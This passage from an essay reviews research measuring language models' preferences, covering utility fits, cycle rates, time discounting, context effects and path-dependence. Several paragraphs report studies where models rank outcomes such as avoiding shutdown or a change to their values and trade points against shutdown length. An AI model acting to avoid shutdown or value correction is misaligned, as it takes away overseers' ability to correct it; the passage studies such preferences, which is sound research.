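Nobody designed the preferences of today's language models in this way, so researchers have to measure them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed 23 models pairs of these and asked which "implied state of the world" each would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then gave every outcome an average utility $m$ and a spread $s$. On their account, a model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2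 with a chance of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right).$$

The function $\Phi$ comes from the bell curve and converts the gap in average utility, relative to the spreads, into a number between 0 and 1. This kind of utility fitted the answers of larger models better, and their preferences formed fewer cycles. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

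The outcomes were supposed to be states, but the models' answers seem to have also reflected what those states might lead to. In 20 small scenarios, Mazeika and colleagues asked about two starting situations and the two endings they might lead to. Larger models gave the starting situations utilities that better matched the chances of reaching a good ending. In the terms of the tenant's table, the study measured something closer to value than to reward. If a model's answers change, it may therefore be because its predictions about what each state leads to have changed.

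The study also varied time and context in a few ways:

| What varied | How | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1,000 dollars now, or between 500 and 30,000 dollars after 1 to 60 months | Later money counted for less, and in larger models the decline was closer to a hyperbola than to an exponential |
| Amount, including years of healthy life | Different quantities of the same good | Utility rose with the logarithm of the quantity |
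| Earlier context | Programming problems and code before the question | Very little |

The result about dates concerns single payments, and the models answered from one point in time. Like the answers Halevy's students gave on the first day, these answers can't show whether a model would later abandon a plan. To find out, a researcher would have to tell the model that the months had passed and ask again.

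The result about amounts can't reveal a maximal endurable time, because a logarithmic curve never rises and then falls. Mazeika and colleagues also dropped cases where the curve fitted badly and excluded models without a consistent discount curve from their main analysis. Both choices make sense for estimating exchange rates, but they could remove the answers that a critic of state-only rankings would want to see.

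The code used as context had nothing to do with kayaks or poverty, so the stable answers show that irrelevant context didn't easily sway the models. The answers provide little evidence about whether a relevant history would have changed them.

Later work suggests that the measured rankings may be less stable than they first appeared. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies a parameter in an outcome's description and checks whether the preference moves consistently in one direction. For example, a model that wants fewer people to fall ill should always rank 10 cases above 20, and 20 above 50. By this standard, current models are "substantially less coherent" than the earlier work suggested. A model can fail this test even if its preferences rarely form cycles, since a ranking that puts 20 cases above 10 can still be transitive.

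*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from the way a model picks a one-word answer. The model gives each possible answer $i$ a score $z_i$ and picks it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe people's choices, with utilities in place of scores. Any model has such scores for any single question, so their existence proves nothing about its preferences. The scores become informative when they are consistent across different questions. In choices between investments, the study found that coherence about the economic content was distinct from indifference to irrelevant features of the question. It did not establish whether the results hold when a model reasons at length before answering.

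Context affects a model's preferences when it concerns the model's job. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment setting. The study extends the comparison to 50 outcomes, including whether the model avoids shutdown or a change to its values. It fits a separate set of utilities in each setting and fixes "no change" at zero in all of them to give the numbers a common reference point. A modeller who wants to predict a model's choices should therefore include its role in the description of the state. But a role such as medical assistant is a fact about the present, and the shift in rankings is not evidence that the model's preferences depend on how it came to have that role.

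*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) includes duration directly in its prompts. A model must choose 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, but choosing 3 also means a shutdown. The prompt rates the length of the shutdown from 0 (none) to 10 (the longest imaginable). A ranking of "on" above "off" would predict the same choice at every rating above 0, so it can't explain a model that accepts a short shutdown for an extra point but refuses a long one. A fixed penalty for each unit of time would be enough to explain it, as it was for the tenant and her months on the sofa. But the scale has no units, so nobody can check whether a 6 carries twice the penalty of a 3.

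All these studies ask models what they would choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether the answers predict how well models do a task. It gives models the same writing task and varies only whether success brings something they ranked high or low. Judges then rate the writing without knowing which outcome was at stake. The paper describes a gap between measured utilities and behaviour. It also cites earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model's ranking of outcomes may therefore predict what it says about a shutdown but not what it does to avoid one.

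Language models would suit a strict test of path-dependence better than people do. A researcher can give identical copies of a model different histories and then offer them the same options. One copy might work through fifty exchanges of a tedious job, while another reads only a summary of it. If both know the same facts and face the same costs but choose differently, the summary has left out something that matters. The researcher can then add details to the summary one at a time until the difference disappears, which shows how much of the past a description of the model's state must include.
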